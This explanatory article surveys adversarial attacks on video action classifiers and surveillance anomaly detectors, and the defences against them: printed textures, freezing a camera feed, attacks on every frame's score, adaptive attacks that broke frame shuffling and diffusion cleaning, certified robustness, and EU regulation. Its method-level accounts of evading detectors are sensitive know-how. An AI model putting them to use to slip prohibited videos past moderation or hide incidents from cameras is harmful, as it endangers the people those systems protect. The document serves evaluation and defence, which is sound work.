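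For the staged test, Xia and colleagues printed the textures, attached them to objects and filmed people performing actions. As a control, they made matching recordings with a white patch in the same place. The printed TARA texture fooled V-JEPA 2 about the next action in 32.1% of cases and about the current action in 28.2%, compared with 28.6% and 23.1% for EOT. These percentages would fit samples of only 28 and 39 videos, in which case TARA's lead would be one or two videos. The printed TARA texture succeeded about as often as the same texture inserted digitally into the real recordings, so printing and filming did not weaken it much.

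The printed test included only V-JEPA 2. Higher figures for other models on the real recordings, such as 58.8% for V-JEPA 2.1 and 50.0% for InternVideo2, come from digitally inserted textures. In a simulation of camera faults, changes in brightness, noise and JPEG compression had little effect on the attack, but strong blur weakened it. A distant security camera would probably blur a small texture and record it with few pixels, so an attack that succeeds at close range may fail at a distance.

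### How to read an anomaly detector's score

Researchers usually measure how well an anomaly detector's scores separate anomalous frames from normal ones with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalous frames that the detector flags against the share of normal frames that it flags, at every threshold.

AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal frame. Suppose three anomalous frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal frames score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The anomalous frame scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of an anomalous and a normal frame, so the AUROC is 78%.

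Random scores give an AUROC of about 50%. An attack can push it lower by making normal frames tend to score higher than anomalous ones, and at 0% every normal frame scores higher than every anomalous one. AUROC covers all thresholds, so an operator cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect per day at their chosen threshold.

### When the video freezes

A detector can miss an event even if no one manipulates the video's pixels. In a staged test for *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems*, Mumcu, Doshi and Yilmaz (2022) interfered with one wireless camera's network connection. The video slowed down, lost resolution and froze, then played too fast until it caught up. Their measurements come from simulating these effects on recordings from two public datasets, CUHK Avenue and ShanghaiTech.

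Two of the three detectors that Mumcu and colleagues tested predict the next frame and compare it with the actual frame. A poor match suggests an anomaly. Slow and fast playback made the frames harder to predict and caused false alarms. A frozen picture is easy to predict, so it should not trigger an alarm. When they froze one test video during its anomaly, the detector's signal did not respond to the event.

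The table shows the AUROC with and without a 500-frame disruption (about 17 seconds) in which the video slowed, froze and then sped up.

| Detector and dataset | Normal video | Disrupted video |
|---|---|---|
| FFPN, Avenue | 85.0% | 68.4% |
| FFPN, ShanghaiTech | 72.8% | 55.0% |
| MNAD, Avenue | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| MOVAD, Avenue | 88.7% | 77.0% |

Even repeating two frames in every ten, a freeze Mumcu and colleagues considered too brief for people to notice, reduced MNAD's AUROC on Avenue from 88.5% to 81.9%. Lower resolution affected FFPN very little.

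An ordinary connection problem can cause the same effects, so the finding concerns reliability as much as security. When the picture freezes, the frames that show the event never reach the classifier, so making it more robust would not help. The system needs a separate check for repeated or missing frames, and it has to treat a frozen picture as a fault rather than a quiet scene.

### Attacking every frame's score

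The attack in *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) takes the same signed steps as I-FGSM but follows the gradient of each frame's anomaly score rather than that of a loss. It raises the scores of normal frames and lowers those of anomalous frames.

Nafez and colleagues attacked seven earlier detectors on five surveillance datasets, using 1,000 rounds and a perturbation budget of 0.5/255. On clean videos, the detectors had AUROCs between 80.5% and 98.7%. Under attack, none scored higher than 12.1% on any dataset.

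Two detectors that use language models to describe the video were only slightly more robust. On UCF-Crime, the attack reduced the AUROC of Holmes-VAU from 88.9% to 14.2% and that of LAVAD from 80.3% to 18.7%.

### Why training through a maximum falls short

A common defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked videos to the training data. This is harder for anomaly detectors because annotators usually mark only whether a video contains an anomaly, not which frames show it. Many detectors therefore take the highest frame score as the score for the whole video and compare that with the label.

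Suppose four frames score 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10. The maximum is 0.90, and a slight change to any of the other scores does not affect it. An attack on the video's score therefore has a gradient only for the first frame:

∇ℓ(max(f(x₁), …, f(x_k)), y) = ℓ′ · ∇f(x_j),

where f gives a frame's score, ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and j is the frame with the highest score. Nafez and colleagues argue that training on such attacks makes the model robust only on its highest-scoring frames, while a real attacker can change all of them.

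The argument holds best for normal videos, where the attack raises the highest score and the same frame remains the target. In an anomalous video, the attack lowers the highest score, and once that score falls below 0.85, the second frame becomes the target. An attack with many rounds can therefore target more than one frame.

Nafez and colleagues attacked an undefended detector with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and measured the AUROC on anomalous videos only. On the MSAD dataset, the AUROC was 48.6% under an attack through the maximum frame score and 0.6% under an attack on every frame's score.

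Nafez and colleagues also tried adversarial training through the maximum. They report no significant improvement, but the AUROC under attack rose from 2.0% to 37.1% on ShanghaiTech and from 0.2% to 26.6% on MSAD. Even after training, both results were below the 50% that random scores would give.

### FrameShield's remedy and its limits

FrameShield labels each 16-frame chunk of a video separately so that adversarial training can attack every chunk. It first trains an ordinary detector and uses that detector's scores to label the chunks of anomalous videos. Because some of these labels are wrong, FrameShield also creates artificial anomalies with reliable labels. It heavily distorts part of a normal video, usually around an object, and moves the distorted area along a curved path. It then trains the whole model, including the video encoder, on attacked versions of all these chunks.

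On UCF-Crime, the AUROC under attack was 78.7% with both sources of labels, compared with 71.3% with only the detector's labels and 68.2% with only artificial anomalies.

The next table compares a version trained without attacked videos with the full defence.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | FrameShield, clean | FrameShield, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6% | 8.0% | 97.1% | 81.3% |
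| ShanghaiTech | 97.4% | 5.4% | 89.5% | 87.1% |
| TAD (traffic) | 93.4% | 7.4% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8% | 9.3% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| MSAD | 86.3% | 8.6% | 78.9% | 76.2% |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 71.0% over earlier methods, but its introduction reports about 53%. Across the datasets, the paper's detector averages an AUROC of 80.1% under attack, compared with 10.4% for the best earlier detector on each dataset, a gain of about 70 percentage points. This robustness comes with a loss of 1.5 to 8.3 points on clean videos.

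Nafez and colleagues also trained four earlier detectors on attacked videos, but those detectors' AUROC under attack reached only 14.2% to 23.1%, so FrameShield's gain does not come simply from comparing a defended model with undefended ones. Two of the four had frozen encoders, so the training could not correct the encoders' weaknesses. FrameShield also withstood two other strong attacks fairly well, with an AUROC of about 72% on UCF-Crime. The researchers used only half of that dataset to save computation, so its figures come from 150 test videos.

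FrameShield is much better at recognising which videos contain an anomaly than at finding the anomaly within them. The figures in the table cover all test videos, and many of the normal frames come from videos with no anomaly. On anomalous videos alone, the attack reduced FrameShield's AUROC from 60.1% to 53.4% on UCF-Crime, little better than random scores, and from 50.9% to 30.0% on TAD. Earlier detectors scored only 60% to 69% on this UCF-Crime test, even without an attack.

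The perturbation budget of 0.5/255 is also very small, equal to half a brightness level. Software can pass such a change to a model as decimal numbers, but ordinary video files store only whole levels, so rounding would remove it from a stored frame. When Nafez and colleagues trained on ShanghaiTech with exact frame labels, the AUROC on clean videos fell from 95.4% with a budget of 0.5/255 to 68.1% with a budget of 1/255. The universal flicker that fooled I3D from any starting frame had an average offset about 90 times as large as the budget in FrameShield's main tests.

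## Defences, adaptive attacks and mathematical guarantees

Developers can defend a video classifier by training it on attacked videos, as FrameShield does, cleaning each video before classification, or trying to detect attacked videos. Results for all three depend heavily on how much the attacker in the test knows about the defence. One defence that shuffles frames kept about 95% accuracy when its inventors tested it with an attack designed to defeat it, but its accuracy fell to 3% in a later test of the same kind.

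### Attacking the defence along with the model

Suppose a system passes each video x through a cleaning step P and then a classifier f. If an attacker uses the gradient of f alone, the cleaning may make the perturbation ineffective simply because the perturbation was not designed to survive P. In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the whole chain f(P(x)) as one model and searches for perturbations that still work after cleaning.

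Some cleaning steps have no useful gradient. For example, JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. A common workaround is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), in which the attacker runs the real cleaning step but computes the gradient as if that step had not altered the video. If the cleaning is random, the gradient differs from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs using expectation over transformation (EOT), the same method used for printed textures.

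An adaptive attack can fail even when the defence is weak. Kinfu and Vidal cite work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who found that some image defences obscure the gradient and so give a false sense of robustness. Many such cases can be caught by checking whether accuracy is higher under the adaptive attack than on clean videos or under an attack designed without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the other attack's perturbation, or none at all, so higher accuracy means the adaptive attack was too weak.

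### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for model parameters θ that work well even on the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(F_θ(X + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ].

Each training update therefore begins with a PGD attack on the current batch of videos. With ten PGD steps, an update takes about eleven passes through the model instead of one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, measured training times on UCF101 with frames of only 112 × 112 pixels. Training with PGD took 102 minutes for a small 3D ResNet and 372 minutes for a Video Swin transformer. Their method took 40 and 115 minutes respectively. It uses a single attack step and shifts fine detail between frames so that the model learns to depend less on that detail.

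They also report better robustness, but some of their tests look unreliable. On HMDB51, the PGD-trained ResNet classified 15.7% of clean videos correctly and 26.4% of attacked ones, so the PGD attack in that test was clearly not working properly. Their results under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little manual tuning, are more plausible. With a budget of 10/255, the ResNet's accuracy on UCF101 was 35.7% with the faster method and 30.4% with ordinary PGD training.

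Kinfu and Vidal found that the strongest training attacks did not produce the most robust model on UCF101. They also tried two ways of varying the attack budget during training. Curriculum training raises the budget gradually from 0 to 12. Adaptive training draws it at random, choosing each budget with probability proportional to the model's current loss at that budget. If the losses at three budgets are 1, 3 and 4, the probabilities are 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. "Adaptive" here refers to the training schedule, not to adaptive attacks.

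The table gives accuracy on clean videos and under PGD with a well-tuned step size α. Adversarial training adds no separate component, so a white-box attack on the trained model is already adaptive.

| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked videos | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Budget 8, strongest attack (α = 1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| Budget 8, weaker attack (α = 8) | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% |
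| Adaptive budget | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| Curriculum, rising budget | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |
| Curriculum, falling budget | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.6% |

Even the best of these models loses 31 percentage points of clean accuracy and misclassifies seven in ten videos at the common budget of 8. The gap between training and validation accuracy widened as the curriculum's budget rose, a sign that the model was partly memorising its training videos.

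Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. Kinfu and Vidal trained a model on four kinds of attack and tested it on a fifth, colour flickering. On a sample of 100 videos, its accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 42.3% for an undefended model. Lo and Patel (2020) had earlier tried giving the network separate normalisation layers for different kinds of attack, in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, but Kinfu and Vidal object that the tests used only weak attacks.

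### Training routers and experts separately

The joint attack on mixture-of-experts models exploits the way a router and its experts fail together. In the same 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues propose a training method with three stages in every epoch. The first trains the router to keep its selection of experts stable under attack. The second attacks the router to find which experts it can be steered to, then trains those experts on attacked clips. The third trains the whole model.

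The loss in each stage includes the ratio

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖² / ‖δ‖²,

where g is the router, an expert or the whole model. The attack raises this ratio to find directions in which a small change to the clip has a large effect on the output, and training lowers it.

The next table shows accuracy on UCF101 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. All the attacks are white-box, and Wang and colleagues designed the joint attack for this type of model.

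| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive training | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Whole-model stage only | 51.7% | 30.2% | 22.6% | 9.8% |
| All three stages | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

In the second row, PGD understated the model's weakness despite having full access to the model. Accuracy was 23% under PGD and 0% under an attack aimed at the model's structure. The three-stage method has an advantage in the last column because it was trained on closely related attacks. Its similar result under AutoAttack, which was not used in training, is better evidence that the gain is real.

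The defended model needs about 62% less computation per clip than a comparable dense model, because it runs only one expert. However, its training is more complicated, and it still misclassifies two-thirds of attacked videos. Its clean accuracy is also low, so it is unclear whether the method would preserve the accuracy of a stronger, pretrained model.

### Shuffling frames

Cleaning methods can protect a model without retraining it. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) builds on the observation that action classifiers make little use of motion. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues took videos that four models had all classified correctly and replaced every frame with copies of a single frame. The models still classified 62% to 69% of the videos correctly. Adversarial perturbations depend much more on frame order, because each frame's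 perturbation works best at its own position in the clip.

The defence replaces each short run of frames with another run that starts a few positions earlier or later. For instance, frames 14 to 16 might replace frames 10 to 12. The system runs the model on ten shuffled versions of each clip and combines the results. The defence reduced clean accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for I3D and 11.9 for ir-CSN.

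Under an I-FGSM attack that had a budget of 4/255 and did not account for the defence, I3D kept 94.1% accuracy and SlowFast 89.1%, but a fourth model, X3D, kept only 37.6%. Hwang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with EOT, which left SlowFast at 94.8%. They suggested that EOT could not average over so many possible frame orders. But SlowFast was more accurate under the adaptive attack than under the non-adaptive one, so the adaptive attack was too weak to test the defence properly. It was also weaker than I-FGSM against undefended I3D, leaving 5.5% accuracy compared with 0.3%.

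*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) retested the defence with a SlowFast classifier on Kinetics-400. Accuracy was 80% under a PGD attack with the same budget of 4/255 that was not adapted to the defence. It fell to 4% when PGD used BPDA and to 3% when the attack also used EOT. The test used only 100 videos, but the drop from 80% is too large to be due to chance.

Shuffling cannot disrupt a perturbation that is identical on every frame, which suggests an easy way around this defence. Hwang and colleagues also computed such perturbations, and reduced the accuracy of undefended I3D to 17.9% and SlowFast to 27.5%.

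Shuffling also removes information that some classifiers need. Hwang and colleagues made a toy dataset of eight classes that differed only in direction of movement. With the frames in random order, accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A surveillance model that must distinguish fighting from dancing would probably lose more accuracy than one that can recognise horse riding by the presence of a horse.

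### Restoration networks

A restoration network learns to undo the damage from a perturbation. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) put one, called OUDefend, inside a 3D ResNet to clean the model's internal features. One branch enlarges the feature maps to preserve fine detail, and another shrinks them to capture the broader scene. Lo et al. trained OUDefend together with the classifier on attacked videos. Their test was adaptive because the white-box attacks computed gradients through both.

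OUDefend increases the number of parameters by only 1.8%, but it does little to improve robustness to small perturbations. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 34.18%, compared with 33.94% for ordinary adversarial training. It helped more against adversarial borders, raising accuracy from 74.8% to 81.8%. Lo and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of attack, so no single model achieved all these figures. Their clean accuracy of 77.9% comes from another model, trained only on clean videos.

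Later comparisons do not show a consistent benefit from OUDefend. In tests by Wang and colleagues on UCF101, it did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training on a 3D ResNet but worse on Video Swin, and training the ResNet with it took more than twice as long. The mixture-of-experts model trained with OUDefend had an accuracy of 2.6% under the joint attack.

Kinfu and Vidal placed a restoration network in front of the classifier instead. Accuracy on UCF101 was 81.1% on clean videos and 63.8% at a budget of 8, far above anything they had achieved with adversarial training alone. However, they note that the attack did not target the restoration network. The attack was therefore not adaptive, and comparing these results with the earlier table would overstate the benefit of the restoration network.

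### Cleaning with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates video by removing noise step by step. A defence can add noise to a suspicious video and have the model remove it. Because the model learned from ordinary videos, it tends to restore the scene without the perturbation. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the original picture.

VideoPure uses a public video diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. It adds noise while keeping neighbouring frames consistent, then removes the noise in six steps. At each step, it estimates the complete clean video and moves that estimate away from the input to disrupt any remaining perturbation. The classifier labels all seven resulting versions, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

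Jiang and colleagues compared several cleaning methods on about 100 UCF101 videos that the classifier, a non-local network (NL), had originally labelled correctly. The TT attack combines gradients from different arrangements of the frames, so it depends less on their exact order. DiffPure is an earlier diffusion defence for images, which Jiang and colleagues adapted to the same video model. The perturbation budget was 4/255.

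| Defence | Clean | PGD, unaware | TT, unaware | PGD + BPDA, adaptive | EOT + BPDA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 99% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Temporal shuffling | 95% | 84.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 39.6% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 55.4% | 100% | 97.0% |

VideoPure's accuracy under both adaptive attacks was higher than its accuracy on clean videos, so those attacks failed. An attacker who knows about VideoPure could still use the TT attack, which doesn't take the defence into account and left 55.4% accuracy. VideoPure's robustness in this test is therefore at most 55.4%, well below the 85.9% average that Jiang and colleagues report across six attacks.

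An ablation supports the same conclusion. Without the step that moves each estimate away from the input, accuracy was 95.1% under unaware PGD and 69.3% under adaptive PGD. With it, accuracy was 94.1% and 100%. The step therefore did not help remove the perturbation from an unaware attack, and its apparent benefit came from making the gradient harder to estimate. Jiang and colleagues say they wanted to confuse the attacker's search in this way, but a better search may undo that advantage.

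They did try two stronger attacks. Accuracy was 89.1% on NL and 63.4% on SlowFast under Diffattack, which computes more accurate gradients through a diffusion model. Under AutoAttack it was 73.3%, but they tested only 30 videos because one part of the attack took 10.3 hours for a single video. The defence is slow to run, so attacking it and testing it both take a long time.

VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to clean one 32-frame clip on a consumer graphics card, compared with 37.8 seconds for DiffPure. A camera system that classified one such clip every second would need about nine of these cards per camera to run VideoPure. VideoPure improved accuracy less against attackers without access to the classifier than against those with access. When Jiang and colleagues transferred attacks between the classifiers NL and SlowFast with a budget of 16/255, accuracy averaged 50.8% with VideoPure and 32.3%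 without it.

### Detecting an attack

In ordinary footage, a model's output should change little between neighbouring frames after accounting for movement. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses optical flow to check this consistency and flags inconsistent frames. Each check takes 0.03 to 0.4 seconds, which makes the method much more practical for live video than VideoPure.

Xiao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack using EOT and reported that the detection rate stayed almost the same. They also found that perturbations designed to fool one optical-flow estimator rarely transferred to another. This is stronger evidence than a test with attacks not designed around the defence, but the experience with temporal shuffling is a reason to want an independent adaptive test.

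Detection also leaves the operator to decide what to do with a flagged video. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) adds a second stage that tries to remove the perturbation by smoothing within frames and across time. According to Lo and colleagues, this method was tested only against black-box attacks, so the tests do not show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about both stages.

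*PAT* (2021) instead trains a network to recognise adversarial frames, and classes a video as adversarial if the network flags at least three. Its AUROC was 94.2% on a mixture of clean videos and videos with sparse or dense perturbations. The threshold of three reduces false alarms, but altering a single frame is often enough to fool a classifier. A video with only one altered frame would pass unless the detector also wrongly flagged at least two clean frames.

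Consistency checks can also miss attacks. An adversarial border that is the same in every frame may mislead the model consistently, leaving no disagreement between neighbouring frames to detect. The checks may also raise false alarms, because scene cuts and camera flashes cause abrupt changes without any attack.

### Deriving a guarantee

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. A certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019, works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

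Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose a noisy copy of clip x gets the label "bowling" with probability p, which is greater than 1/2. To guarantee that the label stays the same under attack, we need to bound how far p can fall when an attacker adds a change δ with L2 norm r to the clip.

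Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the direction of δ matters. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "bowling" on one side and another label on the other. No other arrangement with the same p loses more probability when the clip moves by r. If the clip starts at distance d from this boundary, then

p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the attack, the distance is d − r and the probability of "bowling" is Φ((d − r)/σ). This remains above 1/2 as long as r is smaller than d. The certified radius is therefore

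R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a probability p of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58. More noise increases the radius only if the classifier still recognises the noisy clips. Since nobody can compute p exactly, the method estimates a lower bound on it from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

A certificate covers every attack within the radius, including adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not guarantee that the label is correct, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, which is slower than the original and often less accurate. Hwang and colleagues tested smoothing on video and found that it reduced I3D's accuracy on clean videos to 77.9%. Accuracy under the I-FGSM attack was 44.4%, but they did not report certified radii.

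### How large a video perturbation is

If every value in the input changes by 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is 8/255 times the square root of the number of values, so the radius a certificate would need to cover it grows with the size of the input.

| Input at 224 × 224 pixels | Number of values | L2 norm of a change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| One colour image | 150,528 | 12.2 |
| 16-frame colour clip | 2,408,448 | 48.7 |

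Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large image dataset, at a radius of 0.5. The image perturbation in the table is 24 times this radius, and the clip perturbation is 97 times. A perturbation of size 0.5 changes each value by only 0.08 brightness levels if it is spread evenly over the clip. The same perturbation can change a single pixel by about 74 levels in each colour.

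Taking more samples cannot close this gap. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A radius of 48.7 would require a σ of about 12.8, nearly 13 times the brightness range. No classifier could recognise a video through that much noise, and each certificate would require running the model 100,000 times.

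Attacks that change only one frame can still exceed the image radius. A budget of 2/255 on a single frame, which fooled I3D 83% of the time, allows an L2 norm of up to 3.0, six times that radius. Replacing one frame with a different picture produces an L2 norm of 97 if the pictures differ by 64 levels per value. Strong flicker and adversarial borders also exceed the radius, and inserting an extra frame shifts every frame after it.

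### Certificates for patches and frames

Some guarantees assume a limit on where an attacker can make changes rather than on how large they are. Levine and Feizi (2020) certified image classifiers against patches by classifying many small parts of a picture and counting the votes. A patch can change only the votes from the parts it touches, whatever colours it contains.

The same reasoning works when an attacker can alter only a limited number of frames. Suppose a system divides a clip into 15 separate groups of frames, classifies each group on its own and takes a majority vote. If 12 groups vote "harmless" and three vote "violence", an attacker who alters four frames can change at most four votes. The vote is then eight to seven, so the label stays the same even if the attacker replaces those frames completely. Changing five votes could reverse it. The guarantee does not cover flicker or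 borders, which affect every group, or inserted frames that move later frames into different groups.

Majority voting suits an action that fills the clip, but it would miss a violent event visible in only three groups. Taking the maximum score would flag that clip, and is guaranteed to do so if an attacker can alter at most two groups. This method gives no guarantee against false alarms.

Wu and Kwiatkowska's *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2020) addresses models that combine a convolutional network with a recurrent one. It calculates bounds on the smallest change in optical flow that could alter the label, assuming a known limit on how quickly the model's output can change with its input. Because the bounds apply to estimated motion, they do not translate directly into a pixel budget such as 8/255.

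## What moderation and surveillance require of a classifier

A moderation classifier can be right about 99.5% of uploads and still be wrong about most of the videos it flags. Prohibited videos are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless videos can produce more false flags than there are violations. For the same reason, an attack can let many prohibited videos through while barely changing overall accuracy.

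### Rare violations among a million uploads

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 videos, of which 1,000 break the rules. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of those 1,000 and misses 50. If its false positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless videos. Its precision, the share of flagged videos that break the rules, is then only 950 out of 5,945, or 16%.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The classifier makes 5,045 errors in a million decisions, an accuracy of 99.496%, but a system that never flagged anything would make only 1,000 errors and have an accuracy of 99.9%.

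Precision depends on how common violations are:

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of videos that break the rules, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. On a test set in which half the videos are prohibited, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.5%. UCF-Crime has the same balance, so precision measured on it would be far higher than on a working camera. To reach even 50% precision on the million uploads without losing recall, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%, roughly a fifth of its current rate.

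Whether a precision of 16% is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged videos. If moderators spend two minutes on each, reviewing all 5,945 takes about 198 hours. If the platform removes flagged videos automatically, it removes about five harmless videos for every prohibited one.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 violators use an attack with an ASR of 60%. The classifier would have caught 190 of them without the attack, but 114 of those 190 now evade detection.

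| | No attack | 200 violators attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited videos missed | 50 | 164 |
| Recall | 95.0% | 83.6% |
| Precision | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.496% | 99.484% |

The number of missed violators more than triples to 164, while accuracy falls by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The attackers are a fifth of the violators but account for 124 of the misses. Recall among the attackers is only 38%, but a platform that measures recall only across all violators would not see this.

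If a share *a* of violators use an attack with success rate *s*, recall falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *as*). Laboratory studies estimate *s* but not *a*, and their conditions may differ from the platform's. If one violator in a thousand used the attack instead of one in five, the attack would add less than one miss per million uploads.

### Cameras that score every second

A surveillance system has fewer events to find than a moderation system and many more chances to be wrong. If 500 cameras each produce one score per second, the system makes 43.2 million decisions a day. At one false alarm per million decisions, it raises about 43 false alarms a day. If five real incidents occur that day and the system detects them all, about one alarm in ten is genuine.

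Published detectors are far from that rate. The detector by Sultani and colleagues had a false alarm rate of 1.9% on normal test videos, which would produce about 820,000 false positives a day across the 500 cameras. Merging every ten consecutive positives into one alarm would still leave 82,000. An operator could raise the threshold, but the system would then miss more incidents.

Accuracy per decision is even less informative in surveillance than in moderation. An attack that hides a two-minute assault makes 120 of the day's 43.2 million decisions wrong, which lowers accuracy by less than 0.0003 percentage points. An attack that makes one camera raise false alarms for ten minutes adds 600 wrong decisions, about 14 times the usual daily total but only 0.0014% of all decisions. An operator therefore needs to know the share of incidents the system detects and the number of false alarms per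 day, with and without an attack.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per million decisions would take three million decisions on harmless footage without a false alarm, if the decisions were independent. The 500 cameras produce that many in 100 minutes, but neighbouring seconds from one camera are nearly identical, so a convincing test would have to run for much longer, through different weather and lighting.

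France ran a trial of such systems around the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games in Paris. A law of May 2023 let software search camera footage for certain events, such as abandoned objects, dense crowds and people entering closed areas, but did not allow facial recognition or other uses of biometric data. The evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that performance varied widely with the type of event, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software was better at detecting people in closed areas than at detecting abandoned objects.

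The committee's findings concern working camera networks, so they are more relevant to operators than results on YouTube clips, but they cover ordinary errors, not resistance to attacks. In April 2025, France's Constitutional Council struck down an extension of the trial because it did not belong in the transport security bill that contained it. The Council did not rule on the software's accuracy. The government then put another extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

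### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the rules, the EU's AI Act is the most explicit about adversarial examples. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, too.

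Researchers treat resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of robustness, but the EU AI Act places it under cybersecurity. In Article 15, robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while the paragraph on cybersecurity (reproduced by activeMind.legal) calls for measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion" where appropriate. A detector misses the same event whether a camera's video freezes because of a bad connection or because someone interfered with the connection, but the robustness duty applies in the first case and the cybersecurity duty in the second. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2024) conclude that both terms require resilience against disruptions to performance, and they find shortcomings in how the Act sets out the two duties.

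Article 15 sets no maximum ASR, minimum robust accuracy or perturbation budget. It leaves measurement to future benchmarks and methods, whose development the Commission must encourage. A provider could therefore test a detector only against a budget of 0.5/255 and argue that this was appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would have no figure in the article to cite.

Many video systems fall outside these duties. Annex III of the Act lists only specific high-risk uses in fields such as biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list includes emotion recognition and identifying people at a distance by their faces, but not content moderation. A detector of abandoned bags or overcrowding that uses no biometric data, like those in the French trial, may also fall outside the list, even when the police operate it. A detector of road accidents could be covered if it serves as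 a safety component in managing traffic. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The duties do not yet apply. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.

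Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarified the scope of a further grace period for systems already on the market. In general, these systems must meet the duties only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Camera software that a private operator buys in 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet Article 15.

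### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Moderation classifiers fall under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries and does not cover surveillance cameras. Its Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires providers that use automated moderation to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 17 February 2024, and providers must report at least once a year.

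The Act requires platforms to report errors, but it sets no limit on those errors and does not require separate figures for attacked videos. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The Act also prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor uploads, so a platform may have no automated classifier and therefore no error rate to publish.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, object that the law does not define "accuracy". Taken literally, the term would mean the share of correct decisions, which they consider unsuitable when prohibited videos are rare. They argue for reporting precision and recall instead. The law also does not specify which dataset a platform should use or who decides the correct label.

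Measuring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to find the prohibited videos that the classifier missed. In the example without an attack, 50 of the 994,055 videos that the classifier did not flag are prohibited, or about one in 20,000. Reviewers sampling at random would have to watch roughly 400,000 videos to find 20 of them. Wei, Zufall and Jia propose using classifiers to divide the videos into groups and sampling each group at a different rate, so that reviewers spend more time where misses are likely.

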